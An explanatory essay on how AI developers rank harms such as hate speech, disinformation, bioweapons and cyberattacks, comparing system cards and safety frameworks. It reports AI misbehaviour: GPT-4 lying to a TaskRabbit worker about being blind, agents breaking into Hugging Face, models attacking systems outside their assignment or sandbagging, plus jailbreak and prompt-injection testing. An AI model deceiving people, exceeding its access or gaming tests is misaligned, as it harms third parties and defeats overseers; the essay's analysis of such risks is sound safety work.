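# How AI developers rank the harms they test for: hate speech, disinformation, weapons and cyber risk

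## What are risk categories, and how can one tell which rank highest?

Before a company releases a new AI model, its staff and some outside specialists test the model for ways it could do harm. Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. They sort the possible harms into risk categories, such as hate speech, self-harm, biological weapons and cyberattacks. A developer may publish a single score in a table for some categories, while for others it pays scientists to write tests, brings in outside examiners, and promises to hold the model back if the results are alarming and its protections are inadequate.

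Good tests take experts and time, so no developer can test every harm equally, and someone has to choose which harms get more effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, reports that 12 scientists with doctorates took one set of 156 biology questions just to establish what a good human score looks like.

The ranking usually depends on severity, which is how bad a harm would be, and likelihood, which is how probable it is. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers from more than 30 countries, calls on institutions to act on AI risks in proportion to both. In principle, one could multiply the two to get an expected harm and rank by that, but the numbers are missing where they matter most. A pandemic engineered with a chatbot's help would be extremely severe, but its likelihood is a matter of judgement, whereas anyone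 can count cases of a mild and common harm such as an insulting joke.

### Three documents

A developer names harms in three places, for different readers.

A usage policy sets the rules for a developer's customers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force from 20 November 2026, lists harassment, hate-based violence, weapons development, malicious cyber activity and real-money gambling together under the heading "Protect people", without ranking them. Customers who break any of the rules, whether on gambling or weapons, may lose access or face other penalties. Child sexual abuse is the only category for which OpenAI announces a further step, which is to report apparent cases to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States. A usage policy therefore shows what a developer forbids but gives little indication of which harms it fears most.

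Developers release a system card (some say model card) with a model to report the results of its safety tests. OpenAI describes its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) as a detailed report of its work to understand and mitigate the model's risks. Researchers and commentators read these cards closely. In *GPT-5.6*, thezvi went through that card section by section and complained that readers often see a score but cannot tell whether it is good, especially when the developer has changed its methods since the last card. The tests in a system card can also be based on the developer's usage policy. Anthropic drew its test topics for Claude Opus 4.1 from its usage policy and reported harmless responses to 98.76% of the requests that violated it.

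A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on severe risks, and it applies to more than one model. It sets out which capabilities the developer will measure, the level at which the developer will act, and what it will then do. The first was published in September 2023. By December 2025, there were enough for *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the non-profit AI evaluator METR, to compare twelve. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). This is version 2, and it may soon be replaced. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was already working on a replacement, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform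 for sharing AI models.

Regulators now read safety frameworks too. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one, and in May 2026 OpenAI released a companion document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026).

### A hate speech test and a biological weapons test

The harms in these documents fall into two kinds, and developers test them in nearly opposite ways.

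Content categories, such as hate speech, are kinds of output that the usage rules forbid. A developer tests for them by counting how often the model produces or refuses such output. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August 2026 update of the models in ChatGPT, describes a test made of conversations that resemble difficult cases from real use. OpenAI built them around situations that its existing models did not yet handle well, then measured the share of the new models' responses that did not break its policy. On hate, the larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.982 and the smaller one, Luna, scored 0.965. The score is roughly a refusal rate, though a model also passes when it gives a harmless answer without refusing.

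OpenAI chose the conversations to be hard, so a score of 0.982 does not mean that 1.8% of replies in ordinary use are hateful. The score is also fairly coarse. All six models' scores in the hate row are 1.000, 0.982 or 0.965. Those steps would fit a test of 57 conversations (or a multiple of 57), and with 57, a single bad reply would change the score by about 0.018. OpenAI accordingly treats the differences from the previous model as statistical noise.

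More important for ranking, OpenAI publishes no pass mark for these scores. It released the August 2026 update although Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on gore (0.765, down from 0.827), sexual content (0.914, down from 0.970) and self-harm in long simulated conversations (0.901, down from 0.967). OpenAI addressed two of these drops. It added a separate safeguard to keep graphic erotic content from users, and its trials with live traffic had shown no increase in bad replies about self-harm. OpenAI also writes that the content tests check whether the model meets "our safety bar", so a very poor hate score might well delay a launch, but outsiders do not know where that bar lies.

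The other kind is threshold categories, for which a safety framework sets a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers required safeguards or holds back a release. The usual example is biological weapons, which most developers group with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as CBRN. The developer wants to know the model's uplift, or how much it adds to what a person could already do without it. One can think of uplift as the chance of success with the model minus the chance without it.

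OpenAI has two such thresholds for biology and chemistry, which METR quotes in full. A model reaches "High" if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help towards a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering cycle without a human. Because the baseline for "High" is 2021, a new model that only matches its competitors still provides uplift, though it might provide none compared with everything on the market today. Meta instead asks how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, which appears to set a higher bar once similar models are available.

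Developers cannot measure this uplift by letting novices make a pathogen, so they use substitutes. OpenAI assumes that a novice's main obstacle is practical laboratory skill, especially the kind people learn by doing and seldom write down, and it runs four tests of that skill. One consists of 322 virology questions from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on catastrophic biological risks. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with a picture, and offers four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its warning level at 31%, about the 80th percentile of those experts. GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at release in September 2026, scored 55.78%.

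Astra scored above the warning level on three of the four tests. On the fourth, a set of questions about repairing faulty laboratory protocols, it scored 41.36%, below the warning level of 54%. OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution, and added that further laboratory studies might change this classification. Under its framework, OpenAI deploys a High model only after safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. Astra stayed below the line on four newer tests of biological design, which bear on the Critical threshold.

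Content tests estimate what a model tends to do in ordinary use, while capability tests look for the most it could do if misused. A refusal therefore counts as a success in a hate speech test, but in a biology test the model may still know the answer, and someone may later persuade it to respond. For this reason, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct. On one set of 60 questions, this raised Astra's score from 63.33% to 90.00%, above the warning level of 80%. In the August update, OpenAI ran the content tests at the model's lowest level of reasoning effort, where the vast majority of use takes place, and the capability tests at the highest.

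Some harms, such as weapons, appear in both OpenAI's usage policy and its safety framework. Outsiders also test whether the model refuses to help with weapons. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, for instance, Sol refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. OpenAI's usage policy also covers hate speech, but its safety framework has no threshold for it.

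### Inferring the order

Developers seldom publish an explicit ranking. The Astra card is a small exception, in which OpenAI explains that it prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones because biological threats are potentially more severe. Otherwise, readers have to infer the order from what developers do, and some actions are much better evidence than others.

The best sign that a developer ranks a harm highly is whether a test result can block a release. A developer can lose money and perhaps its lead over competitors through a delay, so its willingness to accept one shows that it takes the harm seriously. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared, nine contain conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. In *Path to Astra*, of 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards.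 By then it had paused internal work with Astra that did not comply with its new controls. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for more time to meet its safety standards. The weakness of this sign is that developers judge their own models. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decision and a board committee may oversee it, but the decision remains the company's.

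The next test is whether the developer has set a threshold for the harm. A developer that has written down in advance what would alarm it can later be caught ignoring it, unlike one that merely mentions a harm. Cohere and NVIDIA both name discrimination in their frameworks, but METR counts neither company among the nine that set capability thresholds. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it placed nuclear and radiological weapons among its "Research Categories", areas that could pose severe risks but do not yet meet its five criteria for tracking. They therefore rank below chemical and biological weapons at OpenAI. A threshold is weaker evidence than a power to block because the two do not always go together. METR finds that the coding company Magic sets thresholds but no conditions for halting deployment, while the Korean firm Naver sets such conditions but no thresholds.

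The amount of testing and outside review also indicates how highly a developer ranks a risk, though it can mislead. In the system card for the August update, hate speech takes up one row in a table of text tests and one in a table of image tests, while biology and chemistry fill about seven pages and cybersecurity about six. For Astra, OpenAI reported ten biological tests of its own and gave SecureBio a version of the model trained not to refuse. But AI self-improvement, a full threshold category, gets less than a page in the August card. Prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or file hijack the model, is not a Tracked Category, yet the security firm Gray Swan tried 1,810 such attacks on Astra, perhaps partly because hijacked agents are a direct worry for business customers. The amount of testing also depends on the model's ability. OpenAI skipped the Critical biology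 tests for the weaker GPT-6 Luna because it had scored below an earlier model on all the High ones.

The order of sections in a card is the weakest sign of how a developer ranks harms, and it seems to follow a house template. OpenAI puts content tests in section 4 of the Astra card and the threshold categories in section 10. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 covers biology and AI research in section 2, cyber in section 3 and harmful requests in section 4. Another Anthropic card also puts cyber ahead of child safety, bias and election integrity. If order meant importance, OpenAI would care more about hateful text than about biological weapons, and Anthropic would hold the opposite view. But when METR compared their frameworks, both companies had capability thresholds for biological weapons and neither had one for hate speech. Order is a poor guide even within the Astra card, which opens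 its summary with the model's cyber capabilities but leaves the tests of them until section 10.

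## How did the lists change from GPT-2 to the models of 2026?

### Fake text

OpenAI first held back a language model because of the danger of fake text. In February 2019 the company announced GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any passage a user gave it, but released only a small version. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages while it and outside researchers watched for misuse, and published the largest that November.

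If the best sign of a harm's priority is whether it can delay a release, deceptive and abusive text was at the top of OpenAI's list in 2019. But the delay cost OpenAI little revenue, because it did not yet sell access to its models.

The GPT-3 paper of 2020 repeated these concerns and added others. Its section on broader impacts covered deliberate misuse, such as misinformation, phishing and fraudulent essays, then bias about gender, race and religion, and then energy use. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites some later evidence on persuasion from outside researchers. One group found that GPT-3 could do tasks useful for changing the narrative on a topic. The report also cites findings that appeals on charged political issues by models such as GPT-3 were nearly as effective as those written by people.

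### Twelve risks in the GPT-4 card

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and attached a system card to the technical report. The card lists the risks that OpenAI had explored, in this order:

- hallucinations (false statements that sound right)
- harmful content
- harms of representation, allocation, and quality of service (roughly, bias)
- disinformation, including organised influence campaigns
- the spread of weapons, both conventional and unconventional
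- privacy
- cybersecurity
- risky behaviours that may emerge as models improve (such as seeking power or resources)
- interactions with other systems
- economic impacts
- acceleration (a race between developers that lowers safety standards)
- overreliance

The order of the list is a poor guide to importance, as it is in the later cards. OpenAI says in a footnote that the list is not "an optimal, hierarchical taxonomy", but admits that saying so does not stop it from favouring some perspectives. OpenAI adds that the categories overlap, since bias, misinformation and harmful content are often hard to separate.

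OpenAI's list of risks for GPT-4 covers weapons under two headings. One tester connected the model to a literature search, a molecule database, a chemical supplier's catalogue and a tool for planning syntheses, and it found purchasable alternatives to a harmless leukaemia drug. OpenAI notes that someone could repeat the procedure with a dangerous compound. This result appears under "interactions with other systems", four places below the weapons heading.

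How OpenAI chose the areas to test is more informative than the order in which it listed them. From August 2022 it recruited more than 50 outside experts in fields ranging from fairness and disinformation to biological risk, nuclear risk and cybersecurity. OpenAI says it chose these fields mainly because earlier models had shown problems there or because users were taking more interest in them. It also started from a hypothesis about which areas carried the highest risk, but severity was not one of its two main reasons. It acknowledges that its way of finding experts probably favoured risks that are "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms".

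OpenAI also tested the areas in different ways. For content, it wrote prompts meant to elicit hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice, sorted the replies with classifiers and human reviewers, and compared versions of the model during training. For disinformation, weapons and cybersecurity, it relied mainly on experts who probed the model by hand.

Harmful content is therefore the harm measured most clearly. When given text snippets from a public set, taken from the web, that models tend to continue in offensive ways, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. It also responded to requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. But when a tester asked for an antisemitic message that Twitter would not take down, the released version of GPT-4 still wrote a sentence declaring its dislike of people who follow Judaism.

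Testers concluded that GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many domains, especially with a human editor. It gave seemingly plausible suggestions when asked how to turn two factions of a group against each other. OpenAI reports no score for this finding, which rests on the testers' judgement.

The weapons test was closer to a measurement because testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. They found that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without loss of accuracy. This was an early test of uplift, although it measured time saved and not success at making anything. GPT-4's answers were often vague or wrong, particularly when testers asked for instructions with many steps. OpenAI adds that the testers did not try to estimate how likely anyone was to use the model for this purpose.

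Outside cybersecurity specialists found that GPT-4 could explain some software flaws if the code was short enough to fit into its input. It did poorly at building exploits, the programs attackers use to take advantage of such flaws.

None of these results could have stopped the release automatically, because the card contains no capability thresholds. However, OpenAI's closing advice to developers recommends that they require assurance that a model is safe enough if it is above a "safety critical threshold".

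OpenAI says concern about acceleration was one reason it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before launching GPT-4, even though acceleration is second from last on its list. It also hired forecasters with good track records to predict how its choices would affect the race between developers. They expected that waiting another six months or launching more quietly would slow the race. I would not read too much into this, since acceleration was only one of several reasons and OpenAI does not say how much it mattered.

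The remedies OpenAI describes in most detail concern content. It filtered erotic text out of the training data. It then used GPT-4 itself to grade the model's replies against written rules about extremism, sexual material, harassment, hate and self-harm, and rewarded proper refusals. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse malicious hacking requests, but the card covers this in one sentence. Judged by effort, offensive and illicit content ranked high in 2023, regardless of what the footnote says about order.

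One test of GPT-4 covered a risk that later lists would include. OpenAI gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, which tested whether the model could copy itself to new servers and gather money or other resources without human help. In one task, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating on their own, but it could not train them further for the task and never had the version that OpenAI released. OpenAI called this risk speculative.

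### The turn to severe risks

ARC's evaluation team later became METR, the organisation that compared the twelve safety frameworks. By its own account, METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic became the first company to try it that September, with its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic modelled the policy on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens, so models with more dangerous abilities require stricter precautions.

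Anthropic's policy dealt with catastrophes that people might cause by misusing a model, for instance to make biological weapons, and catastrophes that a model might cause by acting on its own. It set no level for hate speech, bias or disinformation.

Some of the pressure came from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who in May 2023 signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. In November, Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where governments issued a declaration expressing special concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and AI that amplifies disinformation. They also mentioned bias and privacy, but only as general matters to address. OpenAI (2023) released its first Preparedness Framework in December, which tracked cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy.

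At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks of this kind. According to METR, four more had joined by December 2025. Under the Seoul commitments, companies were to set thresholds for severe risks but could decide for themselves which risks those were.

The companies mostly chose the same risks. METR finds that their frameworks most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, while only some cover advanced persuasion or a model's ability to replicate itself. Because the companies were working from a shared idea and could read each other's documents, their twelve similar lists are weaker evidence about which risks are worst than twelve independent judgements would be.

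### The cards of 2023 and 2026 compared

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra covers many of the same harms as the GPT-4 card, but in very different proportions. The table below gives approximate page counts for GPT-4 and rough percentages of the card's whole text for Astra, including appendices that OpenAI added later in September 2026.

| Harm | GPT-4 card, March 2023 | GPT-6 Astra card, September 2026 | Change |
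|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | First on the list; about a page | Section 7; a few lines and a chart | Down |
| Hateful, sexual and violent content | Second; one to two pages, mostly examples | Section 4; tables of scores, about 3% | Down in space, but better measured |
| Bias | Third; about two pages | No heading in sections 4 to 8 | Down |
| Disinformation | Fourth; one to two pages | No heading in sections 4 to 8, and not a threshold category | Down |
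| Weapons | Fifth; one to two pages on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons | Section 10; biological and chemical tests, about 10% | Up |
| Cybersecurity | Seventh; about a page | First point in the summary; tests in section 10, about 6% | Up |
| Autonomy and misaligned behaviour | Eighth; about two pages | Sections 8 and 9, about 30% | Up most |
| Economic impacts, acceleration | Tenth and eleventh; one to two pages together | No heading in sections 4 to 8 | Down |
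| Overreliance | Last; about a page | Section 6 tests emotional reliance, a related harm | Changed |
| AI self-improvement | Not on the list | Section 10; about 4% | New |
| Prompt injection | Not on the list | Section 5 | New |

A missing heading shows that OpenAI no longer regularly includes a harm in the tests it reports when it releases a model. OpenAI may still be working on that harm, because it can study bias or jobs elsewhere and publish the results separately.

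Cybersecurity rose at least partly because the models became much better at it. In 2023, GPT-4 could explain a flaw but struggled to build an exploit for it. OpenAI later had its own specialists set Astra to break into a widely used browser, but did not let them offer ideas or steer the research. Within 29 hours, Astra had found several unknown flaws and built a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

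The outside evidence is a little milder. Irregular, a security firm, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 problems in one set of tests, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but found no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Even so, Astra is far more capable at cyber tasks than GPT-4 was, and a developer that ranked risks only by severity would also have moved cybersecurity up.

Autonomy was once a speculative worry, but OpenAI has since seen its own agents break into Hugging Face. It then built a test that gives a model extremely hard hacking problems and a chance to cheat by attacking a system outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning effort, mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra did so in none.

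The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, got a more worrying result with a different test. It told Astra to solve difficult hacking problems in a simulation where internet access seemed to be available by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so nobody knows how far these figures apply to real systems. But developers have already seen this kind of behaviour outside the laboratory, whereas ARC could not say that of self-replication in 2023.

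Disinformation's fall in the lists is harder to explain this way. Testers already thought that GPT-4 could rival human propagandists, and there is little reason to think its successors write worse propaganda. The fall therefore seems to reflect a decision about where the harm belongs rather than a finding that the models had become harmless.

OpenAI still tests for everyday harms as well as catastrophic ones, and its content tests now cover the ways a chatbot might hurt a vulnerable person over weeks of use, in addition to offensive text. The Astra card includes separate tests for users under 18 in six areas, including eating disorders, self-harm and access to age-restricted goods. It also includes long simulated conversations about mental health and emotional reliance, in which a second program plays a user who pushes the model towards bad replies. The GPT-4 card has no equivalent to either.

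The largest change in effort is in the safeguards. In 2023 OpenAI described how it removed erotic text and taught the model to refuse. For Astra, OpenAI describes layers of monitoring for biological, chemical and cyber misuse, including classifiers that analyze the model's internal activity and pause a reply before the user sees it. It also ran automated searches for biology and cybersecurity jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. One measured part of that work used an estimated 200,000 hours on A100-equivalent chips, or about 23 years on a single chip.

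## By what criteria do developers pick the harms that can hold back a release?

OpenAI aimed those searches at biology and cybersecurity because both are Tracked Categories in its Preparedness Framework. Most developers name the severe risks they test for without explaining how they chose them. OpenAI has been an exception since April 2025, when it published version 2 of the framework, which includes a written rule that outsiders can check its choices against.

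### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI tracks a capability when the risk it creates passes five tests:

- Plausible: someone can trace a chain of causes from the capability to a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt capability tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: at least one plausible scenario in the area would cause severe harm.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI, at least not on that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker.
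- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because nobody has a workable remedy.

A risk must meet every criterion to make OpenAI's list, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. It says it set this bar high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many smaller harms.

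OpenAI took its criteria partly from Meta, as it acknowledges in a footnote. Meta had published four criteria about two months earlier, treating measurability as part of plausibility. OpenAI made measurability a separate criterion.

OpenAI has discretion in applying the listed criteria. It first judges whether a capability presents "a real risk of severe harm", drawing on its own research, outside experts, industry bodies and the US government. If it finds such a risk, it "may decide" to track the capability, but it doesn't have to. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the scenarios behind each tracked category.

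The consequences also vary by category. Under OpenAI's table of safeguards, a model that reaches High in biology and chemistry needs strong security controls and protection against misuse before outside release. A model that reaches High in cybersecurity needs these too, plus protection against misalignment (the model acting against its developer's intentions) before large-scale use inside the company. A model that reaches High in self-improvement needs only the security controls. In all three categories, OpenAI promises to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

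A developer could therefore list a harm but set its threshold so high that it rarely matters. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the height of OpenAI's thresholds, especially in cybersecurity. Those thresholds have since had some effect. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and it confirmed that rating a few weeks later.

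### Five harms put through the tests

The table below applies the tests to five harms. For the first four, OpenAI has published an overall verdict but not the result of each test. Biological weapons and cyberattacks must have passed every test, because OpenAI tracks them. An asterisk marks an entry that follows from OpenAI's wording but is not OpenAI's own judgement.

| Harm | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable | Result |
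|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tracked |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tracked |
| Nuclear weapons | Doubtful* | Not yet | Yes | Doubtful* | Yes* | Research Category |
| Election influence campaign | Yes* | Partly* | No | Arguable* | Arguable* | Outside the framework |
| Mass hate speech | Arguable* | No* | Only in extreme cases* | No* | Usually not* | No threshold; no published verdict |

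Biological weapons fit the criteria best. OpenAI expects that a new agent as dangerous as those the US Centers for Disease Control puts in its top class could kill millions of people, and that society would have few ways to stop it.

Cyberattacks meet the criteria less clearly. Criminals break into networks every day, and most victims recover. At the High level, OpenAI's main worry is that automation will multiply existing kinds of attack. This counts as net new only because the test allows for scale and cost, so a familiar attack becomes a new outcome if an unskilled person can launch thousands of them cheaply. Cyberattacks meet the severity criterion because of worse scenarios, such as attackers taking over military or industrial systems, and one such scenario is enough to qualify the whole category.

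OpenAI leaves nuclear weapons off its tracked list, although it does not doubt their severity. It says that a working weapon requires classified expertise, fissile material and special equipment, and that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. The physical obstacles make the harm less plausible and the secrecy makes it harder to measure, but OpenAI does not specify which criterion the category fails. Measurability seems the likelier reason, because OpenAI describes most Research Categories as needing more study before they can be measured rigorously. It still trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building weapons, and it plans to strengthen safeguards with the US government if a model becomes capable enough.

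OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in the same revision. It doesn't directly explain why, but says the framework covers only harms that meet its definition of severe. A campaign that swung a national election might kill nobody and do economic damage that no one could calculate, so it might fall outside that definition. Whether persuasion fails the other tests is more debatable. People ran influence campaigns long before 2021, but a model might let three volunteers do the work of a state agency. Persuasion would then qualify on the same grounds of scale and cost as cyberattacks. An election result is also hard to reverse, even if the persuasion took months.

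OpenAI reports scores for hate speech to three decimal places, but they don't meet the criterion for measurability, which calls for tests that track the potential for severe harm. A refusal rate of 98% doesn't measure how likely a massacre is. Hateful propaganda has contributed to mass killing, as it did in Rwanda in 1994, but the propagandists there used radio and newspapers, so it is hard to call the outcome net new. The more common harm is abuse that reaches millions of people and hurts each of them a little, which cannot count as severe unless someone converts it into deaths, grave injuries or dollars.

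OpenAI seems to have applied the tests less strictly to AI self-improvement, its third tracked category. It called this risk plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, but also described it as a "hard-to-track" acceleration with "hard-to-predict" consequences. That description fits poorly with the requirements that a risk be measurable and lead to severe harm by an identifiable path. A good argument for tracking self-improvement anyway is that much faster AI research could outpace the precautions against every other risk. OpenAI makes this argument elsewhere in the framework, but none of the five tests contains it.

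### How Meta, Google and Anthropic choose

Meta (2025) started with a list of catastrophic outcomes to prevent, worked out how an attacker might use a model to cause each one, and then identified the abilities the model would need. To get onto the list, an outcome had to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Meta argued that this let it concentrate on the most urgent dangers, which it took to be cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, instead of theoretical risks that its technology might never present. It also wanted to avoid "unduly hindering innovation".

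Meta's second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, keeps the four criteria but changes the baseline for "net new". In 2025 Meta compared against existing tools and resources, so a danger might have stopped counting as new once a rival's chatbot could produce it. Meta now compares against a world without general-purpose AI. The phrase "uniquely enable" also has a smaller role, as one of the ways a model can reach the Critical level. A model reaches High if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to one of the listed attacks, and Meta then deploys it only with safeguards it has tested.

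In the second version, Meta also admits that some catastrophic harms do not meet its criteria because they unfold gradually or because people can partly remedy them. It calls these harms serious but sets no threshold for them and leaves them to other processes.

However, Meta does not apply its criteria strictly. Its list now includes loss of control, which it defines by the failure of two safeguards: the ability to evaluate a model before deployment and the ability to monitor it afterwards. Meta does not list the harms that would follow, since many of them, and their timing, may be unforeseeable, but it assumes that they would eventually include a catastrophe. This may be a sensible way to handle an unfamiliar danger, but it is hard to reconcile with criteria that require an identifiable causal path and an immediate or irremediable result. Meta has accommodated a risk to human control, as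 OpenAI did with self-improvement, but neither company has done the same for slow damage to elections or public trust.

Meta's list of catastrophic cyber outcomes includes fraud on a huge scale, such as "pig butchering", in which a swindler befriends a victim over a long period before taking their savings. The victims lose their money separately and often slowly, but Meta adds up the losses and treats the total as a catastrophe. Whether a scattered harm passes these tests therefore depends partly on whether the developer chooses to add up the cases.

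Google relies less on a checklist. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers the areas where early research suggested that significant or severe risks were most likely to arise: CBRN, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a group that combines AI research with misalignment. The company analysed the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and set Critical Capability Levels at the minimum abilities a model would need to follow them.

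Google also considers how quickly a harm would occur, but it does so when setting security levels, after it has listed the harm. It acknowledges that harm from manipulation would come more slowly and that society could defend itself, and it treats this as a reason not to demand very expensive security for the model. It still keeps the manipulation threshold and recommends the same security level as for CBRN and cyber. Google lists manipulation even though it calls the threshold exploratory and the research behind it "nascent", so it does not wait for mature measurements before listing a harm.

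Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google addresses risks in proportion to their severity. In April 2026 the company added a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. A model's ability to help with a smaller chemical attack can now trigger a review. So far the tier covers only CBRN and misalignment, and Google has not extended it to everyday harms.

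Anthropic starts from a general commitment, in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. When it revised the policy in 2024, it explained that it also monitored other risks, and that its usage policy dealt with misinformation, incitement to violence and hateful behaviour. Later revisions have often adjusted the thresholds for risks the policy already covered (Anthropic, 2026). In March 2025, for example, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

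Anthropic keeps a threshold even when it becomes hard to tell whether a model has crossed it. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It kept the threshold and published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

### Severity without likelihood

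OpenAI's tests can rank one risk above another that has greater expected harm. In an example with invented numbers, one model creates a 1% chance each year of an outbreak that kills 10,000 people, or 100 expected deaths a year. Another contributes to 300 deaths every year through bad medical advice, one at a time and in different places.

| Invented case | Chance in a year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year | OpenAI's severity test |
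|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak | 1% | 10,000 | 100 | Pass |
| Bad medical advice | 100% | 300 | 300 | Fail |

The medical advice is three times as deadly on average, but only the outbreak can become a tracked risk. OpenAI also does not specify the period over which to count deaths. The advice would kill 3,000 people over ten years, which exceeds the threshold if the count covers the whole decade.

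The plausibility test does not correct for this, because it requires a causal path but sets no minimum probability. If the chance of the outbreak fell to 0.01% a year, the expected toll would be one death, and the outbreak could still pass the test.

With a larger disaster, the two methods give the same ranking. An outbreak that killed a million people would need a yearly chance of only 0.03% to match the 300 deaths from bad advice. OpenAI has deaths in the millions in mind when it describes its Critical level for biology. Anyone who puts the yearly chance of such an outbreak at one in a thousand would rank biology above medical advice on expected harm alone.

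It would take many years of experience to settle the matter. If the risk of an outbreak is 1% a year, there is about a 90% chance that none will happen in ten years (0.99^10 ≈ 0.904). There would then have been 3,000 deaths from bad advice and none from outbreaks, even if both estimates were right.

### The case for the tests

Developers have a good reason not to rank by expected harm alone, because checking before a release matters most for harms that they could not correct afterwards. If the developer in the invented example noticed the bad medical advice after a month and fixed the model, about 25 people would have died. It would discover the outbreak risk only after an outbreak had killed 10,000 people.

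The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include several of the largest developers, makes a version of this argument in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). It holds that some risks deserve special rules because the harm would be large, could credibly occur, and could be instantaneous or irreversible once triggered. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is much more critical of the companies but accepts a similar premise. It points out that older industries became safer by learning from accidents, and that some AI harms could be too large or too permanent to allow this.

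Developers also have other ways to deal with scattered harms, such as retraining a model, suspending accounts, investigating misuse and changing the rules for customers. Halting every release until nobody could get the model to produce an insult would be expensive and would probably prevent little harm.

The strength of this defence depends on whether the other tools work. In the example, 300 people die every year, so the developer has not fixed the problem. If it could have found the fault in advance, delaying the release by a few weeks to repair the model would have been well justified. The defence is also weaker for models with open weights, which anyone can download and alter. Google warns that releasing a model's weights may allow others to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A harm that a company could fix in its own chatbot in a month may therefore be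 impossible to fix in an open-weights model.

### Two objections

The measurability test favours risks that are easy to study, which has little to do with how bad they are, as the nuclear case shows. The test has a practical purpose, since without a measurement nobody could tell when a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI also promises to develop better tests for its Research Categories, so that some of them may move up. If it suspects that a model is deliberately underperforming in a safety test (known as sandbagging), it may assume a cautious upper bound for the model's ability. Until better tests exist, it could treat other poorly measured risks the same way.

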